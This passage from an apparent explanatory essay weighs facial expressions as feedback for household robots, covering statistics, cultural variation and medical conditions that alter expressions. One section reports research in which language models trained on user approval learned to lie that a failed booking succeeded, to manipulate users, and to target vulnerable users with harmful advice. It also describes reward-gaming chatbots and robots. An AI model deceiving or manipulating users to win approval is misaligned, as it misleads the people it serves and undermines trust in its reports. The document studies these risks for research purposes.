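| Smile | 60% | 62% | 0.97 | 19.5% |
| Shocked face | 23% | 3% | 7.7 | 66% |
| Grimace | 21% | 0% | about 17, after a correction | about 81% |
| No grimace | 79% | 100% | 0.79 | about 17% |

On these figures, a smile should barely change the robot's estimate of approval, but after a shocked face or a grimace, an error is more likely than not. The absence of a grimace is only slightly reassuring, because most errors don't produce one.

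The grimace counts need a correction because nobody grimaced when there was no error. Dividing by zero would give an infinite ratio, and a single grimace would make the robot certain of an error. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count and one to each total, which turns 9 of 43 and 0 of 39 into 9.5 of 44 and 0.5 of 40. Adding a whole case to each count and two to each total is also defensible, but it lowers the estimate from 81% to about 69%.

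The estimate from the shocked face is no more reliable, because the 3% represents a single interaction. Using exact counts instead of rounded percentages changes the estimate from 66% to 69%. One more interaction with a shocked face outside an error would have lowered it to 53%. Some people were also counted more than once because they came back for more coffee.

The two percentages for the smile have a different problem, because they cover unequal lengths of time. People had roughly half a minute to notice each error and smile, while an average interaction lasted about five and a half minutes.

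If the smiles outside errors were scattered at random, people smiled in only about 8% of ordinary half-minutes. The ratio would then be about 7, and seeing a smile would raise the estimated chance of an error from 20% to about 64%. But if the people who smiled kept smiling from start to finish, the ratio would be 0.97 again. We can't tell from the published counts which assumption is closer to the truth. Stiber and colleagues report that companions, passers-by and phones prompted smiles, as well as the robot. Under either assumption, these smiles are not useful evidence that the robot did well, and they may be evidence that it did badly.

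### What a correlation of .30 is worth

The experiments on feelings and faces found an average correlation of .30, which allows a more favourable estimate. Suppose a teacher approves of half the robot's actions and smiles half the time. If approval and smiling correlate at .30, a robot that guesses "approves" when she smiles and "disapproves" when she doesn't will be right (1 + .30)/2 of the time, or 65%, compared with 50% if it guessed at random.

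This figure is approximate. The .30 is a correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of an expression. If both follow bell curves and the robot records only whether each is above its midpoint, the figure is nearer 60%. The estimate is also generous, because the experiments measured emotions and not approval.

At 65% accuracy, a smile has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.86. A robot that already expects approval 80% of the time should raise its estimate to 88% if its owner smiles and lower it to 68% if she doesn't. Approval is still the best guess in both cases, but a robot using a fixed table that gives +1 for a smile and 0 for a neutral face would treat one placement as a success and the other as having achieved nothing.

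### Ten smiles in a row

Weak evidence can add up. If each smile has a likelihood ratio of 1.86 and the smiles are independent, ten of them multiply the odds of approval by 1.86¹⁰, or nearly 500. That would raise a robot's estimate of approval from 50% to 99.8%.

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built a learning method on this principle. A teacher says "right" or "wrong" after an action, and the agent treats the word as evidence about whether the action was the best one, without converting it into a reward. It calculates the probability as

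C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the chance that any one label is correct, and Δ is the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs". With C at .65, a lead of one gives 65%, a lead of four gives 92% and a lead of ten gives 99.8%.

The researchers tried this with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher's labels were inconsistent, methods that turned them into fixed rewards sometimes did worse than an agent with no teacher. The new method did about as well as that agent or better. However, it was given C, whereas a household robot would have to estimate how often its owner's smiles are correct.

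Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough feedback, the agent should be able to find the best action with certainty, as long as C is not one half. That is true if the errors are independent, as they are when a computer flips labels at random. But a person's smiles have shared causes. If a guest is in the kitchen, the owner may smile at all ten plates out of politeness.

Suppose the owner smiles at everything on one day in ten. On other days she smiles at 65% of the placements she approves of and 35% of those she doesn't. The robot places ten plates the same way, and she smiles each time. She either approves of all ten placements or disapproves of all ten.

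| | Chance of ten smiles |
|---|---|
| She approves | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.112 |
| She disapproves | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.100 |

Ten smiles in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, so they should raise a robot's estimate that the teacher approves from 50% to 53%. A single smile would raise it to 62%. Ten in a row are weaker evidence because they mostly indicate that this is a day when she smiles at everything. Seven smiles out of ten would raise the estimate to 92%, since the three blank faces rule out that kind of day.

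A less extreme version of the problem limits any robot that averages its owner's expressions. If the errors in any two readings correlate at .3, ten readings give about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand give about as much as 3.3.

Politeness of this kind affects the owner's face after good and bad placements alike, so the robot can cancel much of its effect by comparing her face after upright plates with her face after tilted ones on the same evening. This comparison does not remove the effect of amusement, which is more common after failures, so more amused smiles would make the robot more confident of the wrong answer.

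### A robot that learns to fail

The estimates so far are for a robot that only watches. A reinforcement learner also acts, choosing whatever has earned the most reward.

Suppose a robot's owner smiles 30% of the time when it quietly puts a spoon in the basket, and 60% of the time when it fumbles the spoon and sends it spinning across the floor. Each smile counts as +1 and anything else as 0. After trying each action 20 times, the robot has typically collected six smiles for the basket and twelve for the floor. It correctly learns from these rewards to predict 0.3 for the basket and 0.6 for the floor, so it starts throwing spoons on the floor.

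Smiles are 30 percentage points more common after the flying spoon than after the quiet success, so subtracting 1 for each frown would help only if frowns were more common after the flying spoon by an even larger margin.

A robot that used the same figures as evidence would draw the opposite conclusion. The likelihood ratio of a smile for success is 0.3/0.6, or one half. If the robot started out 80% sure that it had succeeded, a smile should lower that to 67%, and a straight face should raise it to about 88%. But these updates are reliable only while the figures hold. If the robot can raise its estimate by keeping the teacher's face straight, it might learn to work when she isn't paying attention. The ratio may then be badly wrong, because it was measured when the robot wasn't trying to influence her face.

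### Agents that have learned to provoke a response

Researchers have built systems that learn to make people smile, in some cases intentionally. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) rewarded a robot only with its listener's smiles and laughter. The robot chose among three types of joke, funny faces, sounds and combinations of these. Each of 24 students had one session with this robot and one with a version that chose at random.

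Across both sessions, the learning robot produced no more amusement than the random one. It did better in first sessions alone, but the researchers made that comparison after noticing that session order had affected the results. The learning robot's behaviour had clearly changed, though. It apparently used one category of action at least seven times out of 25 in 88% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the random robot. Students sometimes rated the random robot funnier, which Weber and colleagues attribute to its greater variety.

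A comedian is supposed to make people laugh, so rewarding it for laughter nearly matches its goal. The reward and the goal were also close in *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), where the system drew sketches. Software recorded the faces of 28 people as they looked at the sketches, and the system then learned to produce drawings that it predicted would get more smiles and fewer frowns. After this training, it drew cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers.

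People might smile back at a drawing of a smiling cat without thinking the drawing is better, so the researchers also asked viewers to choose between sketches from the new system and the original. Viewers preferred the new system's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. Learning from faces had therefore improved the drawings as well as the reactions, even though the recordings contained many misleading smiles, including smiles at a scribble, at the idea of a computer drawing, and at the viewer's own face on the webcam. Jaques and colleagues suggest that a machine motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against their interests.

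An experiment with chatbots gives less support to that hope. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) drew rewards from written conversations, including signs of laughter and positive feeling in the user's replies. A program that only maximised reward exploited it. When rewarded for asking questions, it asked only questions and made every message as long as possible. The researchers therefore added a penalty to their better versions for straying from ordinary language.

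Jaques and colleagues had people rate chatbots on five seven-point scales and added the ratings together. The version that drew the most positive reactions from users scored 11.3, while the original chatbot, which had not learned from reactions, scored 16.0. People reacted more positively to the trained version but had a lower opinion of the conversation. The researchers suspect that the trained chatbots had too little data and became repetitive.

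Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most worrying results in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on simulated users' approval, the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

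In another task, where only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and behave properly with everyone else. Filtering the training conversations through a second language model reduced the harm in some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others. The study shows that a learner can discover deception by trial and error, but not how often real people would reward such behaviour, because other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues attribute the deception to imperfect feedback rather than to their training method.

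None of these systems was a household robot that broke things to make people laugh, but comparing the sketches with the bookings suggests when approval is likely to mislead a robot. People looking at a sketch could see everything the system had produced, and the aim was for them to like it. People booking a ticket saw only what the model told them. Someone whose robot loads the dishwasher is somewhere in between. If she smiles at the tidy front row and the robot has pushed a chipped bowl to the back, her smile rewards that too.

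### What a weak cue can still do

A weak cue is safer when the robot does not try to maximise it. The simplest such use is to flag moments worth checking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one placement in ten is unusual, and that the owner's face moves after 80% of the unusual ones and 10% of the rest. Multiplying the old odds of 1/9 by the ratio of 8 gives new odds of 8/9, so a movement means a 47% chance that the placement was unusual.

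These signals would make a terrible reward, because more than half would be false alarms and the rest would not show whether the surprise was good or bad. They are quite good for deciding which moments of video to keep, or when the robot should look at the rack again with its own camera. Whether or not the owner's smiles mean approval, this use is justified if she reacts more to unusual events than to routine ones and a second look takes little effort.

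The robot can also use a face to decide when to ask a question, which costs more because it interrupts somebody. If asking would reveal an error in time to correct it, the robot should ask when

chance of an error > cost of a question / cost of a missed error

Reading the teacher's face is useful only when it can move the robot's estimate across the threshold for asking. If a missed error is three times as bad as an unnecessary question, the threshold is 33%. On the coffee robot's uncorrected figures, a robot starting at 20% would ask after a shocked face, which raises the estimate to 66%, but not after a smile, which lowers it to 19.5%. With a crystal glass, a missed error might be ten times as bad as a question. The threshold would then be 10%, and the robot should ask whatever the teacher's expression.

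The robot arm that paused and asked its human partner how the task was going used a threshold like this. It flagged a facial reaction when its software classified more than half of a four-second window as a likely response to an error. If the person answered that nothing was wrong, the robot temporarily became less sensitive. Stiber and colleagues designed it never to ask outright whether it had made a mistake, so that people wouldn't start to think it was error-prone.

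The robot also learns from each answer what one of this person's expressions meant, and with enough answers it could start to count her smiles as evidence. But if it asks only after she reacts, it never learns what her blank face means. To estimate a likelihood ratio, it also has to ask at random times occasionally, including when she seems to have noticed nothing.

The robot would need many answers from its owner to calibrate its reading of her smiles. Suppose she smiles at 30% of the placements she approves of and 10% of the others, a ratio of 3. With 20 answers of each kind, the robot would expect six smiles at approved placements and two at the others, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100 of each, it would expect 30 and 10, which is much more convincing. If she disapproves of one placement in five, the robot needs answers about roughly 500 randomly chosen placements to collect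 100 disapprovals. Calibration is therefore worthwhile only if the robot will use the result many times, or if she gives her verdict anyway by correcting the robot.

The answers must come from the owner, not an observer. Janssens and colleagues point out that none of the earlier studies of robot failure they reviewed used people's explicit feedback as the standard for training or testing. Calibration must also cover the task in question, since the same person may smile at good sketches and at bad spoon-handling. Different people may also need different ratios.

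Even a good calibration goes out of date. In the sketching study, viewers' average expressions of sadness increased with the number of drawings they had already seen, so the same face could mean something different at the start and end of a session. A robot that relies on smiles should therefore keep asking for an occasional explicit verdict, and stop counting smiles if they no longer predict it. Its reward should also be based on these verdicts, because rewarding it for smiles would give it a reason to change the behaviour it is trying to measure.

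## Do smiles and frowns mean the same in different cultures?

A company that sells dishwasher robots around the world would like to calibrate its face-reading software once, in one country. This could fail because people elsewhere make different facial movements in the same situation. It could also fail because they interpret the same movements differently, which matters if the software learned from labels that people gave to faces. Or people might agree on what a smile means but smile much more or less often. An engineer needs to know which problem has occurred, because some are much easier to fix than others.

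### The same faces at weddings and fireworks

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) is the largest study of the situations in which people make particular faces. It used six million public videos from 144 countries. One program labelled the facial expressions, and another identified what was going on, such as a wedding or a practical joke. The first program was trained on 186,744 short clips that English speakers in India had labelled with words like "amusement", "awe" and "pain".

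Each of the 16 expressions occurred in distinct situations that were similar around the world. For example, "awe" was more common in videos of fireworks, and "triumph" at sporting events. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) reports that the 12 world regions shared about 70% of these associations. The faces in the videos might have influenced the program that identified situations, so the researchers checked half of the videos using only titles and descriptions, and found a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

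The main objection, which Barrett raises in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, is that the raters who labelled the faces all came from one culture and could choose only emotion words, not descriptions such as "scowl". The raters' beliefs can't easily explain the whole result, because the same program labelled the faces from every region and still found faces with the same label in similar situations. But the labels could hide differences. If people in two countries make different faces when their team scores, and the raters would call both "triumph", the study counts them as the same.

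The raters also watched clips with one face highlighted, so they could probably see some of the surroundings. If they chose "awe" partly because they saw fireworks, the program may have learned to recognise people looking up at a bright sky, which people do at fireworks everywhere.

Alan Cowen, who led the study, agrees that it doesn't reveal what anyone felt. He told Scientific American that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a better feeling in one culture than in another. The study therefore supports the idea that people across the world smile in similar situations, but it can't show that they smile when they approve of something.

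*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) reviews 21 smaller studies that compared facial movements more directly. It finds that spontaneous expressions are largely similar across cultures, particularly for happiness, sadness and fear, though their intensity and frequency vary. One study found no major differences in how 11-month-old European American, Chinese and Japanese infants expressed anger and fear.

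Posed expressions vary more across cultures. When people posed 22 emotions, researchers found consistent core movements but also 104 cultural "accents", such as an open-mouthed pucker for positive emotions in India and a lowered head for negative ones in China. A robot that asks its owner to teach with her face may therefore encounter more cultural differences than one that only watches her react. The advantage of asking is that she at least intends her expression to convey her opinion.

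### Do people read faces alike?

When people match posed faces to a list of emotion words, Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time and people in eastern cultures do so less often, according to Lisa Feldman Barrett's website. Barrett argues that the evidence for universal expressions disappears when experimenters change the task slightly.

Studies of people who have seen few foreign films or photographs provide a stronger test. Carlos Crivelli and his colleagues have studied how people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea interpret faces, and Maria Gendron and her colleagues have done similar work with the Himba of Namibia. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research from industrialised and small-scale societies and concluded that people do not infer particular emotions from particular facial movements reliably or specifically enough to support the common view.

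The online essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* explains that what such experiments prove depends on the task. If an experimenter first teaches someone what "anger" means, a correct answer doesn't show that the person already had that concept. If the experimenter instead asks someone to sort photographs, with no further instructions, and the person doesn't make six piles for the six usual emotions, this is good evidence that people don't all divide emotions in the same way. It is poor evidence against a universal link between certain faces and certain feelings, because people may know about the link and still sort the photographs by something else. A robot depends only on the link, so it doesn't matter how its owner would sort photographs.

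Defenders of universality also say that critics attack a claim nobody made. In a reply to Barrett that Keltner co-wrote, they point out that Darwin thought only a specific set of expressions was universal. This is a fair account of Darwin's view, but it is less useful to an engineer whose software has to score every face.

*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses the complaint about raters from a single culture by having people in six countries interpret faces in their own languages. The 5,833 participants imitated the faces in 4,659 photographs and rated what each expression conveyed. A neural network learned to predict these ratings from the imitations, and the researchers identified 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. But the participants still rated the faces on a list of 48 emotions and mental states,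 so the study answers only part of Barrett's objection.

Rachael Jack's group at the University of Glasgow uses computer-generated faces instead of posed photographs. For *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (2024), Chen, Messinger and colleagues showed 60 Western European and 60 East Asian viewers 2,400 faces each, making random combinations of movements. Whenever a face looked like one of the six usual emotions, the viewer named the emotion and rated its intensity from very weak to very strong. The researchers could then work out which movements had led each viewer to see, for example, strong happiness.

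To compare the two groups, researchers trained a program on the facial movements that one group associated with each emotion and tested it on the other group's. The program recognised happiness, surprise and sadness across cultures, but not how intense they were. It recognised high intensity in anger, but confused anger with other emotions. East Asian viewers took raised cheeks and lip corners as a sign of greater intensity in fear, disgust and sadness, as well as in happiness.

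These results describe the expressions viewers expect to see, which may differ from the ones people actually make. Still, they suggest that software trained on labels from one culture might correctly label a smile from another culture as happy but misjudge how happy the person is. This error wouldn't affect a robot that gets a fixed reward of +1 for any happy face, but a robot that gets more reward for happier-looking smiles could learn to prefer the wrong actions.

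People also draw conclusions from smiles that have nothing to do with emotion. In certain cultures, observers tend to judge the same person as less intelligent when she is smiling, according to The British Academy's *When did humans start to smile?*

### Who smiles more?

Countries also differ in how openly people think they should show their feelings. Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity*, link this to migration. They counted the source countries that had contributed to each country's present population since 1500. Canada has 63, while Pakistan has three. They reason that people who share few customs, and perhaps no language, need their faces to make themselves understood and build trust.

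They compared these counts with the answers of 5,340 people in 32 countries about how they should behave when they felt various emotions. People in countries with more sources were more in favour of showing what they felt, with a correlation of .50 across countries. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Deep national history of immigration predicts wide cultural comfort displaying emotion* points out that the pattern is not simply a difference between East and West, because the countries with few sources include Greece, Poland and Nigeria as well as Japan.

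In a second study, Rychlowska and colleagues asked 726 people in nine countries what makes others smile. People in countries with few sources were more likely to give reasons such as feeling superior. People in countries with many sources tended to mention wanting to be friends, though with only nine countries this second difference could be due to chance. If these beliefs are accurate, a smile at a robot's mistake might more often be a dominance smile in Japan than in Canada. But both studies recorded what people said about expressions, and the surprise experiments showed that people can be badly wrong about their own faces.

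Girard and McDuff, in *Historical heterogeneity predicts smiling*, therefore measured actual smiles. They used software to analyse webcam videos of 866,726 people in 31 countries watching television advertisements in market research facilities. For each person, they calculated the proportion of time spent smiling during the advertisement that made that person smile most. The national averages ranged from 1.7% in Indonesia to 12.5% in the United States, with Japan at 2.8%. Smiling again increased with the number of source countries, the only one of six national characteristics that significantly predicted smiling independently of the others.

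Egypt was one clear exception. It has two source countries by this count, yet Egyptians smiled 10.9% of the time, more than people in any other country except the United States. People in each country also saw their own set of advertisements, so Americans may have smiled more because theirs were funnier.

*Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* avoids that problem by using a Gallup survey that asked people whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. People in countries with more varied migration again reported more smiling and laughter, but also more positive emotion. Some of the difference in smiling may therefore come from how people feel rather than how freely they show it.

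For a household robot, the most important complication is that differences between countries in how much people smile can depend on where people are. Girard and McDuff describe an earlier 12-country study they did with Rana el Kaliouby. People from more individualist countries smiled more than others in market research facilities, but less when watching at home. A company that used the facility data to predict how expressive its customers would be at home could rank the countries backwards.

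### A quieter face with the same meaning

If two countries differ only in how strongly people express their reactions, an engineer may be able to correct for the difference. The best evidence comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, in which people watched short videos, recorded their faces and reported what they felt. The researchers used the average facial reaction to each video to train a model to predict the average feeling it produced. A model trained on Japanese faces predicted Japanese viewers' feelings well, with a correlation of .80, but one trained on American faces could not predict them (.01).

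Someone who saw only that result might conclude that Japanese expressions mean something different. But the researchers then rescaled each measure of expression within each country:

rescaled score = (score − country's average) / country's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. After this step, the American model's correlation for Japanese viewers rose from .01 to .67. The model combined 102 measures of expression, and presumably some were so much weaker in Japan that the original combination no longer worked. Expressions of joy, amusement and disgust were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan.

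A robot could similarly judge each teacher's smiles against that teacher's own average and spread. Suppose smiles are scored from 0 to 100. An expressive teacher averages 30 with a standard deviation of 20, and a reserved one averages 10 with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 26 is slightly below average for the expressive teacher but two standard deviations above average for the reserved one. Without rescaling, a robot that treats 30 as neutral would read the reserved teacher's usual face as mild disapproval.

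Rescaling doesn't make a single reaction much more informative. The high correlations are for averages over many people. From one person's reaction, the model could predict the average feeling a video produced with a correlation of only .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan.

The Japanese sample was also small, at 61 people, and the instructions told everyone to react expressively so that others could understand their feelings. The researchers added this instruction after people in pilot versions said they had suppressed their reactions. The study can therefore show that Japanese and American expressions are similar when people are trying to communicate their feelings, but not whether they are similar when people are trying to hide them. The instruction may also explain why Polish participants' expressions were about as intense as Americans', even though Poles should be more reserved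 under the migration theory because Poland has few source countries.

### Smiling over disapproval

Some people cover an unpleasant feeling with a smile rather than just toning it down. The classic evidence is Wallace Friesen's comparison of 25 Japanese and 25 American students who watched stressful films. Girard and McDuff note that researchers have widely interpreted his results as evidence of a Japanese display rule that people should mask negative emotions in front of authority figures. But a sample of 25 students from each country is weak evidence for a claim about a whole nation.

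*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes further evidence that people in East Asian groups tend to restrain their expressions. In studies of athletes, however, competitors from different cultures reacted similarly in the first moments after winning or losing, and differed only afterwards. If this also happens in kitchens, a robot might learn more from the first instant of a reaction than from the polite smile that follows. The robot would need to spot a brief and possibly faint movement, and to know exactly when the owner noticed the plate.

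An owner alone with her dishwasher robot has no obvious reason to be polite to it. A hotel worker might have a reason if her employer bought the robot and she thinks a manager will see the recordings. A guest might too, if he doesn't want to insult the host's new machine.

### A weak signal or a wrong sign

Suppose a company calibrates its robot on an expressive teacher and then sells copies to two other people. One is reserved and rarely smiles, and the other often smiles to cover her disapproval. The figures in the table are invented, and each robot starts with a 50% probability that its owner approves.

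| | Expressive teacher | Reserved teacher | Teacher who masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles when she approves | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Smiles when she disapproves | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a smile | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Robot's estimate after a smile | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Correct estimate after a smile | 75% | 75% | 33% |

The reserved teacher's smiles are as good evidence as the expressive teacher's, but there are far fewer of them, so the robot would learn the right thing eventually, but slowly. For the difference in smiling between approved and disapproved placements to be twice its standard error, the robot would need to see about 30 of each from the expressive teacher and about 190 of each from the reserved one.

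If the robot treats smiles as reward, more experience with the teacher who masks will make it worse. It will come to prefer the placements she dislikes, like the robot that learned to throw spoons on the floor. Rescaling her expressions would not help, because subtracting an average and dividing by a positive number never changes which of two smiles is bigger. The robot needs information besides her smiles to learn that they mean the opposite of what it assumed.

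Asking her may not solve the problem either, because someone who smiles to avoid giving offence might also say "Yes, that's fine". She would probably answer more honestly on a private screen than aloud in front of a guest, and she might reveal her opinion most clearly by turning the plate round after the guest has left.

To find out how common masking is, researchers would have to show people in several countries the same robot making the same mistakes, both alone and in company, and ask them privately what they thought. Average rates of smiling in each country would not be enough. The teacher in the table who masks her feelings smiles more than the other two, so a company that looked only at how much people smile would expect her to be the easiest to read.

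## Whose faces show little, or show something other than what they feel?

Even within one country, some dishwasher owners will smile at almost everything and others will hardly move their faces. Most of this variation is ordinary, but some people have a medical condition that weakens their facial movements, changes them, or triggers them without a matching feeling. They may still judge a badly placed plate as well as anyone else.

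### Expressive people are not easier to read

In *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024) used software to measure how expressive people were during video calls. It recorded how many facial movements each person made per minute, how long the movements lasted and how varied they were. In the first study, 52 people talked to a researcher who posed as another participant. She chatted with them, told a joke and proposed to keep 80% of a shared bonus. People who moved their faces a lot while chatting also tended to move them a lot while haggling over the money (a correlation of .61).

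A second study used calls between strangers, with 1,315 people in total. How much a person's face moved in one call correlated at .74 with the average for their other calls. For 115 people whose first and last calls were at least four months apart, the correlation was .55. Who the person was explained 58% of the variation in how much their face moved, while who their partner was explained less than 1%. A robot could therefore learn how expressive its owner is and use that estimate for months, assuming she reacts to a machine as consistently as to people.

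Kavanagh and colleagues found that observers thought more expressive people were easier to read but did not read them more accurately. They showed 176 observers clips from the first study and asked, for example, whether the person disapproved of the 80% offer or found the joke funny. They then compared the answers with what the people in the clips had said themselves. The study had readability scores for only 47 people, so it could have missed a modest advantage. Still, a face may move a lot for many reasons, and a robot with an expressive owner will get more smiles without necessarily getting better evidence.

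People also differ greatly in how much they smile. In the second study, the software detected a happy expression about 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. A person one standard deviation above the average would smile 64% of the time, and a person one below would smile 16% of the time. If each smile gave a robot a fixed reward of +1, it would receive four times as much reward from the first person for the same conversation.

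### Sex, age and anatomy

McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, filmed 1,862 people in five countries through their own webcams as they watched ten advertisements each. Women smiled in 26.0% of the videos and men in 19.7%, while men lowered their brows more often (22.0% versus 19.3%). If a robot counted each video with a smile as +1 and each with lowered brows as −1, the average would be about +0.07 for women and −0.02 for men, so it would rate the women as liking the advertisements and the men as slightly disliking them.

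That could even be true, because the researchers compared faces, not opinions. In a 2026 experiment, *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, women's faces were more positive than men's during joyful clips, but women did not rate their own joy significantly higher. The difference in ratings was close to significant, though, so women may also have enjoyed the clips a little more. A difference of six percentage points between the sexes is small compared with the differences between individuals, and a robot would learn much more from watching its owner than from knowing her sex.

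McDuff's study included viewers aged 16 to 82 but did not compare age groups. Children are still learning to control their faces. *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions* cites earlier research in which the ability to produce expressions improved steadily between ages 5 and 13. A child trying to show a robot approval may therefore make a less recognisable face than an adult would.

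Faces also differ in their muscles. The risorius, a thin muscle that helps pull the corner of the mouth sideways, is absent in most people, according to *A Different Pattern of Arrangement of the Risorius Muscle Fibers* (Ferreira-Pileggi, Freire and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a man in whom it formed two separate bands. People without a risorius can still smile, because a different muscle does most of the pulling. Bone structure, skin and fat also affect how a contraction looks, so two people can make the same movement and get different scores from the software.

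### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease makes movements slower and smaller, including those of the face. Doctors call the effect on the face hypomimia, or facial masking. People with it blink, smile, grimace and move their brows less. Most importantly for a robot, masking does not reduce what they feel. *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes an experiment by Simons and colleagues in which patients and healthy people watched amusing videos. The patients said they were about as amused as the others, but their faces showed it significantly less.

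In another of Simons's experiments, participants received a surprise gift at the end. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* reports that 73% of the patients smiled, compared with 84% of the healthy participants. Only 36% of the patients gave a Duchenne smile, with raised cheeks, so a robot that accepted only these smiles would have rejected about half of the patients' smiles. The 11-point gap in smiling is weaker evidence than it appears if the groups were small. *Exploring facial expressions and action unit domains for Parkinson detection* reports that a 2004 study by the same team had 19 patients and 25 healthy participants. Among 19 patients, 11 points is about two people.

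Muscle recordings support the idea that patients' faces move less, and that cameras are not just missing the movement. In *Deficits in the Mimicry of Facial Expressions in Parkinson's Disease*, Livingstone, Vezer and colleagues (2016) placed electrodes on the faces of 27 patients and 28 people of similar age while they watched emotional expressions. People tend to copy such expressions slightly without meaning to, but the patients' muscles responded more weakly than the comparison group's.

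The disease impairs spontaneous expressions most because it damages a circuit between the basal ganglia and the cortex that controls habitual movements. A patient might therefore give a robot clearer feedback by smiling on purpose than by reacting naturally, although the disease affects deliberate expressions too. Simons and co-workers also asked people to smile while smelling something foul, and patients were worse at hiding their reaction. If this extends to ordinary politeness, patients may smile less often than other people, but their smiles may be less likely to hide disapproval.

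Masking is common from early in Parkinson's disease. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, human raters saw it in 45% of newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken medication, and software detected it in 57%. *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* (2026) notes that in people with a particular sleep disorder, masking can precede a Parkinson's diagnosis by up to ten years. An owner may therefore have a masked face before she or her doctor knows why, so a robot can't rely on people to declare the condition during setup.

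### Paralysed faces

Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles caused by damage to the nerve that controls them. It often affects one side of the face, as in Bell's palsy, and can also follow a stroke or an operation. When someone with one-sided palsy smiles, only one corner of her mouth rises. The textbook expression of contempt also raises only one corner, so a robot using the DQN-TAMER table could treat its owner's sincere smile as punishment.

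During recovery, nerve fibres sometimes grow back to the wrong muscles, so a person's eye closes when she smiles or her mouth moves when she blinks. A program might then detect a lip movement every few seconds that has nothing to do with the plates.

People with Moebius syndrome are born with weak or paralysed facial muscles, usually on both sides, and often can't move their eyes sideways. They have feelings like anyone else's, and many learn to express them through their voice, words and gestures. Kathleen Bogart and her colleagues found that observers judged people with severe facial paralysis to be less happy than people with milder paralysis, but judged those who expressed more with their voices and bodies to be happier. A robot that watches only the face would miss what these people express in other ways.

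Cosmetic botulinum toxin injections cause a milder, temporary version of the problem. They weaken the muscle that lowers the brows, which removes most of the frown a robot would look for.

### Autism

The evidence suggests that autistic people make facial expressions somewhat less often than other people and that their expressions can look different, though people often assume their faces are blank. *Alexithymia and Atypical Facial Expressions in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Trevisan, 2018) combined 39 studies that compared 684 autistic people with 674 others. It expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). The last column below converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen autistic person would score lower than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

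| Measure | Difference (g) | Chance that the autistic person scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between expression and social situation | −1.27 | 81% |
| How natural the expression looks | −1.03 | 77% |
| Automatic copying of other people's expressions | −0.55 | 65% |
| Frequency and duration of expressions | −0.38 | 61% |
| Accuracy of posed expressions | −0.33 | 59% |
| Intensity of expressions | −0.06 | 52% |

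The difference in intensity could easily be chance, and autistic people did not react reliably more slowly than others. A robot would therefore get somewhat fewer expressions from an autistic teacher, but they would be about as strong and as quick as anyone else's.

Autistic and non-autistic people's expressions differ most in how they fit the social situation, partly because the two groups differ in how often they share their expressions with someone else. In one small study that Trevisan reviews, autistic children were less likely than other children to share their feelings with adults but more likely to look happy while absorbed in something by themselves. This makes teaching harder for a robot tutor like the one Gordon and colleagues built, which learned partly from a child's expressions. An autistic child might enjoy the game without looking up and smiling at the robot, or smile because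 she has stopped following the game and is enjoying something else.

The differences were larger in spontaneous expressions than in posed ones. A robot might therefore do better by asking an autistic teacher to signal with her face, but even posed expressions can differ from those the software is designed to recognize. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness. They transferred the movements to a standard face to reduce the effect of differences in face shape.

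The autistic participants relied more on the mouth and less on the eyebrows to show anger. Their smiles were less exaggerated and did not reach the eyes. Software that looks for lowered brows could therefore miss their anger, and software that accepts only Duchenne smiles, which involve the eyes, as genuine could discard theirs. The study covered only posed expressions, so it can't show whether the same differences appear when an autistic owner reacts to a plate without thinking about her face.

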